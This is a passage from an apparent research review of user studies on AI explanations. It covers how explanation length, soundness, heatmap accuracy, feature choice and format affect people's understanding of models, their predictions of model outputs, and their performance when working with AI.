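Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, found that fuller explanations helped people better understand how a system worked. Their music recommender first chose artists using the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose tastes best matched the participant's. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs, based on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no computing background listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had picked it.

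The explanations varied in soundness (how truthful each part was) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). The researchers scored each person by subtracting incorrect statements about the system from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four highest scores |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
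| High | Low | Scores among the worst, and many unanswered questions |
| Low | High | Second-highest average score, but the least trust |

The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. The two groups whose explanations were highly complete also found them more worth the effort than the other two groups did.

Each group had four or five people, so one unusually attentive participant could change the ranking, and there were no significance tests. The scoring may also have favoured people who saw fuller explanations, because they had more correct statements to repeat.

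Every group received a sheet with all the song features that the recommender could use, so the more complete explanations did not list more features. Instead, they showed more of the similar listeners, gave the system's confidence and, at the highest level, added a flowchart of the whole process. Participants rarely looked at the flowchart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a better rate than for any other sheet. The study therefore supports telling people how the parts of a system work together, which a list of scored inputs does not do.

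The number of features cited for each song did vary, and Kulesza and colleagues counted this as soundness. The group with the least sound explanations saw only one feature per song, as users of many commercial recommenders do. One participant in this group could not understand why the system kept using loudness and never energy or anything else. The three lowest trust ratings in the study came from this group. People with the most sound explanations, which showed several decision trees at once, focused on these so much that they tended to neglect the flowchart.

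The full list of features also did not stop participants from assuming that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Every participant made this mistake at some point. One person who had read the list several times still asked whether the system considered lyrics, and had to reread the list to conclude that it probably did not. An auditor could use a complete list to check that a model ignores something, but readers may not think to check.

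### Longer rules take longer to use

Other experiments varied length more systematically, using if-then rules instead of scores. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gave people rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables on a rainy day. Participants then decided whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules.

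Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. In one, people worked out a recommendation themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation suited it. Both studies excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of 600 participants in the first and 367 of 900 in the second.

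The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

| Addition to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 seconds | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.3–1.7 seconds | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 seconds | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
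| One more repetition of each input term | 2.1–2.4 seconds | 0.9–1.9 seconds |

The effect of repeated terms was not significant in the second study. The effect of new concepts was significant throughout.

Accuracy changed much less. Lage and colleagues found that none of these additions significantly affected it. In the earlier study, longer explanations slightly lowered accuracy, but after correction for multiple tests the effect was significant only in the medicine version. In that version, people answered slightly more accurately when there were more new concepts, perhaps because the harder material made them concentrate.

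The instructions in both studies put accuracy before speed, so participants could protect their accuracy by taking longer. Hurried readers might make the mistakes that these participants avoided. The exclusions may also have hidden mistakes, since they removed the people most likely to struggle with a long explanation. People also rated longer explanations as harder to use, although Lage and colleagues note that participants paid by the task have a financial reason to dislike anything slow.

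A new concept was a definition that later rules relied on. For example, one line might define an alien as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news, and another might list what windy aliens like to eat. These definitions probably took longer to process than ordinary lines because participants needed every definition to reach the answer but could skip rules that did not apply to the alien. The number of entries a reader has to use may therefore matter more than the number listed.

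This would also explain why ten lines of rules reduced accuracy so little while eight coefficients were so hard to use. People can scan a set of rules for the one that applies, but to predict a price from eight coefficients they have to multiply each one by the apartment's matching value and add the results, and skipping one gives a wrong answer.

In the experiment on length by Lage and colleagues, the type of question mattered more than the length of the explanation. Questions about changing a fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than questions about what the system would recommend, which is as much time as 13 or more extra lines would have added. People also got more of these questions wrong. Refused loan applicants who want to know what to change are asking this harder kind of question, so a list short enough for predicting the lender's decisions may still be difficult for them to use.

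### Removing, grouping and replacing factors

Designers can shorten an explanation by leaving factors out or merging them. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) compared these two approaches with just under 100 people. Participants learned to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two explained examples of each, then classified six new ones without help. In the flower task, a flower had a scent if it had spiky leaves, grew in water or mud, and had a head larger than its leaves.

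The researchers removed any detail that was true of every case. All the flowers had spiky leaves, for example, so the spikes could not help anyone tell scented flowers from unscented ones. The spikes are like the oxygen in Hesslow's burning barn, a real condition that makes no difference to the comparison. The researchers also merged details that had the same effect, so "water" and "mud" became "water or mud".

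Merging details raised accuracy compared with the full explanation (p = 0.009). Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw explanations with both changes answered faster than those who saw the full version or the version with only merged details. The researchers attribute the gain in speed to removal.

These results modestly support the advice to leave out shared causes, which seems to save time without hurting accuracy. But only 15 people saw explanations with removal alone, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). The simplifications were also safe only for the cases the researchers had in mind. People who had never read about the spikes would misclassify a flower without them.

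Merging helped here, while new concepts slowed people down in the alien experiments. The two findings are compatible because the merged explanations used the words "water or mud" where they applied, rather than a new name for the combination. Lage and colleagues likewise found that people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination of conditions was written out in place than when the rules included a defined term for it. Grouping factors under a label such as "credit behaviour" might therefore make a list look simpler but take longer to use.

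For text, what counts as one factor also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how much explanations improve predictions of a language model's answers to questions about a passage. Naming the one to three most influential fragments of text helped on average, but three helped no more than one. Whole sentences were a better basis for prediction than isolated words or parts of words, which can lack the context that gives them meaning even when more of them are listed.

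In tables, some factors are hard to understand even on their own. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan refusal attributed to a low income and a low "character" score. The applicant knows what income is but may not know what the lender means by character.

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026). They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about smoking. They then trained models on five features that were both informative and easy to understand, and compared them with models trained on the five most informative features. For smoking, considering understandability replaced two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight.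 In each data set, the two models were about equally accurate.

When 60 people chose between pairs of explanations, they were more likely to say they understood the one with familiar features, with an estimated probability of 64.5% for the phone data and about 72% for the smoking data. When another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, the ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds. The study measured only perceived understanding. It also didn't test how many features an explanation should list, because both kinds always listed five.

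Its approach to completeness is still useful. Rossberg and colleagues built models that used only five factors, so the short lists still named every input. Using fewer factors can reduce accuracy. On the smoking data, models with all 24 features averaged 83% on balanced accuracy, which gives smokers and non-smokers equal weight, compared with about 75.5% for either five-feature model. The figures come from slightly different training procedures, so the gap is approximate. On the phone data, five features did at least as well as all 19. Because the results differed between datasets, a lender would have to test whether its own model could do without the extra factors.

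### Whether "seven plus or minus two" sets a limit

Designers often justify short lists by saying that people can hold only seven items in mind, plus or minus two. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, apply this limit to whole rows of data, arguing that someone who reads a row of 500 columns one variable at a time would soon exceed it. They object to ranked lists of dozens of features for a different reason, which is that people look for the first satisfactory answer instead of computing the best one. They propose showing typical cases, or typical combinations of a few features, before the individual scores, but they do not test this approach on readers.

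The number comes from the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items at once in working memory, the short-term memory they use while thinking. It does not set a maximum number of factors, for two reasons.

First, the limit applies to what people have to remember, and they can look back at a list on a screen. Someone adding up contributions needs to remember only the running total and their place in the list. Memory matters more when people see an explanation once and later have to act without it, as in the experiment with flowers and cacti.

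Second, one item can hold several pieces of information. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember as nine letters but easy as CIA, FBI and NSA. The same list of factors might therefore contain fewer items for an expert than for a novice. An experienced loan officer might treat missed payments, account age and recent enquiries as one item, a poor credit history, while a first-time applicant has to consider each separately.

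The experiments do not reveal a threshold near seven either. People who saw eight coefficients did worst, even though eight is within the range of five to nine. Accuracy hardly fell when people saw ten lines of rules, which is above that range. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only two factors and eight, so people could start doing worse at three or at seven. Limiting an explanation to five factors may be sensible, but that limit is a guess until someone tests it with the intended readers.

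People also shorten lists for themselves. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted a model's decisions from five facts about each case. Those who saw no explanation concentrated on a few facts and ignored the rest. Those who saw a bar for each factor's contribution, with colours for the two possible outcomes, looked mainly at the largest bars and turned to the smaller ones when the large ones nearly cancelled out. For the refused loan applicant, such a reader would see −14 and −9 against +6 and stop there. An advantage over a fixed limit is that the reader can continue down the list when a case is close.

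The sign of each contribution, which shows the outcome a factor favours, was important. In a larger experiment with 335 people, some participants saw how important each factor was without seeing its sign. The researchers inferred from people's answers that participants in 22% to 35% of these sessions ignored the importance scores and relied on a few familiar facts instead. They did not infer this for any session in which participants saw signed bars.

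Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built simulated participants who reasoned in the same ways and gave them between one and nine facts. As the number of facts rose, the simulated participants predicted the model less accurately without an explanation but more accurately with signed bars. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test on people. It is plausible because the software has already calculated the contributions the bars show, and the reader only has to add them. Adding them is far easier than multiplying eight coefficients by eight values, though it tests arithmetic more than understanding.

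### Who reads the list and for what

Whether a list of factors helps people depends more on what they are trying to do than on how long the list is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study illustrates this, although it wasn't designed to test it. They designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the model's coefficients, which made it easy to see that the model overpriced additional bathrooms. Participants who saw the same $350,000 coefficient were less likely to correct the resulting price than people who had not seen it. The researchers were looking for a weakness in the model, had plenty of time and knew what a coefficient implied, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee.

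In the experiment, showing the full list to people who were pricing apartments did not lead them to look for faults in the model, but the list may still be useful to people who are looking for them. A lender could expect a similar difference between a developer who studies the eight loan factors to test the model and an officer who sees them beside every application.

Time probably also explains part of the contrast with the music study. Sessions there lasted up to two hours, and the researcher's question after each song made participants think about the explanation. People given the soundest explanations often turned back to the sheets for earlier songs to look for patterns. Someone who only glances at an explanation gets none of these benefits, even if the explanation is complete.

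Practice with a list of factors can help people even after the list is removed. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people who had trained with explanations later predicted the model better without them than people who had never seen any. Similarly, in a pilot for the apartment study, people who had seen the clear two-factor model made initial estimates closer to its predictions before seeing them, probably because they had learned how much a bathroom or a square foot added to the predicted price. Eight coefficients are more to learn than two, and these experiments gave people only about ten practice cases. Someone who works with the same model every day might eventually find eight factors as easy as participants found two, but none of these studies followed people long enough to test this.

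Letting readers explore a list could give them the benefits of both short and long lists. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them, and having people make their own estimate first. Kulesza and colleagues similarly propose starting with a concrete explanation of one recommendation and letting users open a more general account of the system. Neither study tested these designs. Hiding the list also carries a risk, since the people who most need it may not have noticed that anything is wrong. A warning that the three-bathroom apartment was unusual helped people whether or not they could see the coefficients, so a similar warning might also help readers decide when to open the full list.

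## Experiments in which people predict the model's output

Researchers test whether attributions help at all by comparing how accurately people predict a model's output with and without them, since comparing a long list with a short one only shows which is easier to use. In the most favourable of these forward-simulation tasks, heatmaps raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while in others no method made a detectable difference.

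These experiments can easily produce misleadingly high scores. Most researchers remove the attributions before the test so that people can't read the answer from them. People can also score well without understanding the model, because anyone who recognises a cat can guess that a good classifier will output "cat". Including many cases that the model gets wrong helps to prevent this.

### How accurate a heatmap needs to be

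In their experiment with curves and a simulated AI, Baer and colleagues controlled how correct the heatmaps were. This is hard to do with a real network because nobody knows the true attributions. They generated randomly drifting curves of 200 points and added a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) somewhere in each. The drift produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so it was hard to tell from the curve alone which one determined the class.

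One group of participants saw the heatmap exactly over the decisive stretch of each curve. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. The 200 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, classified 20 practice curves and learned after each one what the AI had chosen. They then classified 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmap stayed on screen throughout because it did not give away the class.

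| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Participants | Average accuracy | People who named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

At 70% overlap, the heatmap was off by only nine points on a 200-point curve and still covered most of the peak or valley. Even so, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

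The researchers decided in advance that a drop in accuracy of ten percentage points, or two more mistakes in 20, would matter. They ruled out a drop that large between heatmaps that were 70% correct and 55% correct, so making a poor heatmap worse did little further harm. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Real attribution methods could plausibly differ in correctness by 15 points, and the experiment can't show whether their users would notice.

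With fully correct heatmaps, not quite half of the participants predicted well, while many of the others performed close to chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 test curves right. So the poor heatmaps lowered the averages mainly by reducing the number of people who predicted well, rather than by making everyone slightly worse.

Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so the experiment does not show how much a correct heatmap helps compared with no heatmap. People without one would probably have done badly, though, because the curves were hard. The experiment also does not show whether the shifted heatmaps were useless or did harm by drawing attention to the wrong place.

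### Where the model looked and what it found there

Only 14 of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps named the AI's rule, although 59% of that group agreed that they understood how the AI worked. A heatmap shows which parts of the input the model used but not how it used them, so participants had to compare the highlighted stretches of many curves and notice that some rose and others fell. Many named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, not the curve underneath.

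A single sentence, such as "the AI chose class A because this stretch is a peak", would have given these participants the missing part of the rule. The heatmap already covered all 200 inputs, so a longer or more exact list of scores would not have helped them.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found that the same limitation may explain why heatmaps help with some photographs and not others. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks and, after screening, analysed results from about 240 people per task. Participants saw five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times, with new images each time.

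Six groups in each task saw heatmaps from different attribution methods during training, and one group saw none. An eighth group saw heatmaps from a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. This group tested whether any heatmap at all would make people pay closer attention.

The tasks were quite different from each other:

- One classifier told huskies from wolves, but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass.
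- Another told apart two plant families from their leaves, which people without botanical training could not do by shape.
- A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the outputs that participants saw were wrong.

The table gives accuracy in the last of the three rounds.

| Task | No heatmaps | Heatmaps unrelated to the classifier | Six attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9–84.1% |
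| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5–86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1–62.6% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the sliding grey square significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the huskies and wolves, at 84.1%, even though it produces coarse maps and discards evidence against a class. A rough blob over the snow is enough to show that the classifier relies on the snow. Methods that score individual pixels did better on the leaves, which differ in details such as veins and edges. Colin and colleagues also found that the visually simplest maps were the most useful for the huskies and wolves, though not clearly so for the leaves. A heatmap can therefore leave out a lot and still be the most useful if the pattern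 people need to notice is large and obvious.

A standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Correctness clearly mattered in the experiment on curves, but there Baer's team changed only the position of the highlighting. The six methods for photographs also differ in how detailed and cluttered their maps look, so a more faithful map could easily be harder to read.

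Colin and colleagues suggest that people in the fox task needed to know what the classifier had seen as well as where. A heatmap that highlights the ears of both species doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. The researchers estimated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in their subjects and networks.

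### Features that a heatmap cannot mark

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, had earlier found a small benefit with a network that recognises several kinds of object. Their 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether the network would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. Alongside each photograph they saw 12 similar ones with the network's outputs. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels.

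People with saliency maps correctly predicted the network's output 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. Always answering "yes" would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, four times wrongly. Participants did not know how often it did so, but the comparison shows how far they were from being able to predict the network.

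Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they correctly predicted its output for 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%.

The maps did influence what people noticed. When asked which features the network responded to, participants who saw maps mostly named things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. These made up 83.9% of the features they mentioned, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background, colour and lighting. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a map can't mark contrast or brightness even when they cause an error, just as LIME can't list a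 sepia tone. A map may therefore lead people to overlook a real cause.

Missing features cause a similar problem. When the network failed to find an animal, its heatmap usually highlighted very little. A person might say that the network missed the cat because the ears were hidden, but a heatmap can't score ears that are not in the picture.

### Tables, rules and ranges

*Evaluating Explainable AI* found the clearest benefit of attributions with tabular data, where each factor has a name, which tells people more than a highlighted patch of an image does. In the experiments, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two models. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year.

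Each student took two tests before and after seeing explanations, so the first attempt served as the baseline. In one test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the output for new cases. In the other, they saw a case with its output and predicted what the model would do with an altered version. For census data, LIME lists of up to five factors raised accuracy over the two tests by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71% (p = 0.014). For film reviews, the lists raised accuracy by one point from about 63%, with a margin of error of almost ten points either way.

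Some of the improvement with LIME might have come from practice, because everyone took the test without explanations first. However, practice should have helped the students who saw the other four kinds of explanation just as much, and their accuracy on census data improved by between 0.3 and 5.3 points. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the researchers ran 39 tests over ten combinations of data and method, so the result for LIME comes from about four people.

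Another type of explanation combined LIME with three others: a rule that was usually enough to determine the prediction, a similar training example, and a set of changes to the input that would reverse the output. If each had helped people predict the output, the combination should have helped most. It improved people's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on census data and 3.8 on film reviews, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

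One film review shows how inaccurate scores can make a list fail even when people read it carefully. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" made the output negative. LIME listed all three original words but gave each a weight below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91. A reader who trusted those numbers would have expected the output to stay positive.

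The best way to explain a model that uses tabular data seems to depend on the model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed 340 people online a set of weights, a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) or a mixture of the two. The weights and the tree each approximated a neural network that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six facts about each. Participants made 40 predictions, with the explanation on screen for only some of them, and received feedback after each.

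With the explanation on screen, people predicted the mushroom model correctly 78.7% of the time using the tree and 65.6% using the weights. For the wine model, weights helped more: when the explanation was hidden, people who had learned from weights were right 72.3% of the time, against 63.9% for those who had learned from the tree. The researchers suggest that the tree suited the mushroom model because the mushrooms' features affected the output less linearly, though the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree.

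Weights were easier to remember than the tree. People using the tree did much worse when it was hidden, while people using weights did about as well whether or not they could see them. Showing three weights or six made no significant difference, which is further evidence against a strict limit on the number of factors. But the same weights applied to every wine or mushroom, so participants could get used to them, whereas SHAP produces a new set of scores for each case.

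These figures probably make both formats look better than they are, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment also can't show how much either format helped compared with no explanation.

People found it much harder to change an output than to predict one. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked them to alter one fact about a wine so that the model would classify it differently, participants succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning from weights and 26.8% after learning from the tree. For the mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between formats.

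Contrastive explanations are an alternative that states what would have changed the output. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared them with SHAP scores in an experiment on Dutch house prices. The 236 participants had help from a model that used ten facts about each house. One group saw only the model's predictions, and another saw SHAP scores. A third saw a similar house that the model would value at €50,000 less. The fourth saw a range for each fact within which the model would give such a lower value, which the researchers call an interval counterfactual.

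At first, participants saw the model's prediction with its explanation and estimated the real price of the house. People who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than people who saw only predictions, but people who saw SHAP scores or a single alternative house did not. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the paper's conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other formats is too strong.

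Participants then saw 20 more houses without predictions and guessed what the model would predict, receiving feedback and an explanation after each guess. None of the explanations significantly improved these guesses. Röber and colleagues infer that an explanation may help people interpret a prediction they have been shown without enabling them to reproduce the model's behaviour. One possible reason is that each explanation covered changes to a single house, so participants had to work out the general pattern themselves.

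### Influencing a model without being able to predict it

Some people who can't predict a model's output can still push it in the direction they want. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using models that distinguish real hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so they can't predict the models well by judging the reviews themselves. The 173 participants guessed each model's output, then edited the review to make the model less confident in that output without changing the review's opinion. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We".

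Participants worked on 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. During practice, most groups saw highlighting that showed how much each word contributed to the model's output, and the highlighting changed as they edited. During the test, they no longer saw the highlighting but could still see the model's output and confidence change. Each group had about 25 people.

One of the models added up a weight for each word, so the researchers could show people its exact coefficients. People who saw them guessed the model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who saw no explanation. The coefficients helped little, if at all, even though they were perfectly faithful and the model was about as simple as a text classifier can be.

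The coefficients were more useful for editing. During the practice phase, people who saw them reversed the model's output for 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for those who did not. Most of this advantage disappeared in the test. The group given coefficients lowered the model's confidence by about three points more than the other group, which was borderline statistically significant, but reversed hardly any more outputs.

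The other model was BERT, a neural network for language whose outputs depend on how words combine. Two of the groups saw highlighting from LIME or integrated gradients. For two more, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT and based the highlighting on its coefficients. The linear model matched BERT's output on 88.2% of a large set of reviews. One of these two groups also saw a list of the 40 words that the linear model associated most strongly with real or fake reviews in general.

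| Explanation during practice | Outputs guessed correctly | Outputs reversed in practice | Outputs reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Coefficients of the imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Coefficients and 40 general cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped people with editing while the highlighting was visible, but not afterwards. Only the group shown the general cue words reversed significantly more outputs in the test. The group shown only the imitation model's coefficients also reversed more, but that result was weaker.

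Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations between words and outputs without learning how all the words combine. This would explain both results, because people can push an output towards "real" if they know a few words associated with it, but to predict the output they need to weigh those words against the rest of the review.

It also explains why an imperfect imitation of BERT could be more useful than attributions for BERT itself. LIME and integrated gradients explain one review at a time, and a word that matters in one review may not matter in the next. The list of cue words described a pattern across thousands of reviews, so people could apply it to a review they had never seen. The list was a selected explanation, since it left out most of BERT's vocabulary and all interactions between words.

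### Attributions for larger language models

Some researchers studying newer language models have replaced the human participants with another language model. This makes it easier to compare many kinds of explanation, although the results may not carry over to people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used GPT-5-mini to predict how three small language models would answer 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received the small model's answer to a different question about the same passage, either alone or with an explanation.

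Naming the sentence that had most influenced that earlier answer increased the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model, while naming the most influential word changed it by about a point or less. Naming three fragments of text generally helps no more than naming one, but whole sentences were an exception. Naming the top three sentences increased the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, so this predictor could make use of a slightly longer list.

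The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped even more, by 18 to 24 points. It seems to have helped mainly by working through what the passage said, which would help anyone predict any competent model. The reasoning of one model, Llama, improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Experiments with people could also easily confuse a better understanding of the passage with a better understanding of the model.

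*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested whether attributions convey how factors combine. The researchers gave a small language model rules that depended on trigger words. An AND rule required the text to contain all the trigger words, while an OR rule required at least one. Four other language models predicted the small model's outputs for 55 texts.

With ordinary SHAP scores, the predictors confused the two kinds of rule, and they almost always failed when a text contained only some of the triggers for an AND rule. The arithmetic of Shapley values would suggest this result, since the two inputs get the same scores under the product as under the capped sum. The researchers then added a plus or minus sign for each pair of words to show how they interacted. One predictor improved from 44 correct answers to 54, and another from 41 to 53. A third improved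 slightly and the fourth not at all.

The list of single factors lacked information about interactions that two of the four language models needed to make their predictions, and a few added signs supplied it. It is uncertain whether people would benefit, because they would have to understand what an interaction is and remember to use the signs, which the other two models apparently could not do.

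### How much practice adds

In the experiment with curves, practice with feedback did not make up for the lack of an accurate heatmap, even though people could guess the rule and check their guess on the next curve. The group with fully correct heatmaps was reliably better than chance by the seventh practice trial. The other three groups got the same feedback on the same number of curves but never clearly rose above chance during practice.

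Seeing many of the model's outputs, even with exact scores, was also not enough when the input was complicated. The participants who edited hotel reviews tried about seven or eight versions of each, so they saw the model's response to about 225 texts in a 90-minute session. They still could not guess its output for a new review much better than chance. The house-price experiment, with 20 rounds of feedback and ten facts per house, also found no benefit for prediction.

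The successes involved patterns that people could state in a few words, such as "wolves go with snow" or "class A has a peak." A model that adds up hundreds of small effects has no such pattern to discover, and a few dozen examples are too few to learn each effect separately. None of these experiments compared people who received feedback with people who did not, so how much the feedback helped is still a guess. Longer training might also produce different results for people who use the same model every day.

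### Feeling that one understands

In the experiment with curves, other ratings besides people's sense of understanding also bore little relation to their accuracy. Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate the heatmaps on five statements, including whether they seemed complete. The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with accuracy (at most 0.24). Participants appear to have rated their general impression of the explanation rather than five separate qualities.

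The link between how well people thought they understood and how well they performed was somewhat stronger among those with fully correct heatmaps, at 0.28 to 0.43, but it came mainly from those who predicted well. Among people who got fewer than 16 of the 20 test curves right, there was almost no link. These groups are small and the analysis was exploratory, but the pattern is worrying. Users of a real system can't see whether its attributions are correct, and those who have misunderstood seem least able to tell from how confident they feel.

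The students in *Evaluating Explainable AI* rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, from 1 to 7. The combined explanation was among the highest rated for both kinds of data, although it did not measurably help anyone predict. Higher ratings also did not reliably go with correct answers. For film reviews, the estimated effect of moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was between a 2.9-point fall in accuracy and a 5.2-point rise, which is consistent with a modest relationship but not a strong one.

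People do not always overestimate how much an explanation helps them. The saliency maps of cats and horses slightly improved people's predictions without making them more confident, so a study that measured only confidence would have found no effect.

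## Experiments on people's decisions and on finding model errors

Organisations usually show people attributions to help them make better decisions or notice when a model is faulty. People who can predict a model's output may still fail at either task, so researchers also test decisions and fault-finding directly.

### How a person and a model can do worse together

Suppose the lender's model makes the right decision on 80 of 100 applications, and an officer working alone gets 65 right. With the model's advice, the officer overrules 15 of its decisions. The model was wrong on five of those and right on ten, so the pair gets 80 + 5 − 10 = 75 right. The advice improved the officer's decisions, but the lender would have done better using the model alone.

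Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. This officer does both. A good explanation would help the officer tell correct advice from wrong advice. But an explanation that merely persuaded the officer to accept all the model's advice would raise the pair's score from 75 to 80, so an experiment would show a benefit even though the officer had learned nothing about when the model fails.

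*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. There are more effect sizes than experiments because many experiments had several conditions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) incorrectly describes the 370 effect sizes as 370 studies. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

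The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where the AI was better, teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Where people were better, teams did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

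Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well teams did. This is discouraging for attributions, but the analysis combined all kinds of explanation, and the results varied far more between experiments than chance would produce. Attributions could therefore still help with some tasks and hurt with others.

### Highlighted words and confidence scores

In most early experiments that reported a benefit from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so any display that made people follow the AI more often would have looked helpful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) lists several of these experiments. In one, people's accuracy at detecting deceptive reviews was 51.1%, the AI's was 87.0% and the team's was 74.6%.

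Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews usually highlighted the words that LIME scored as most influential.

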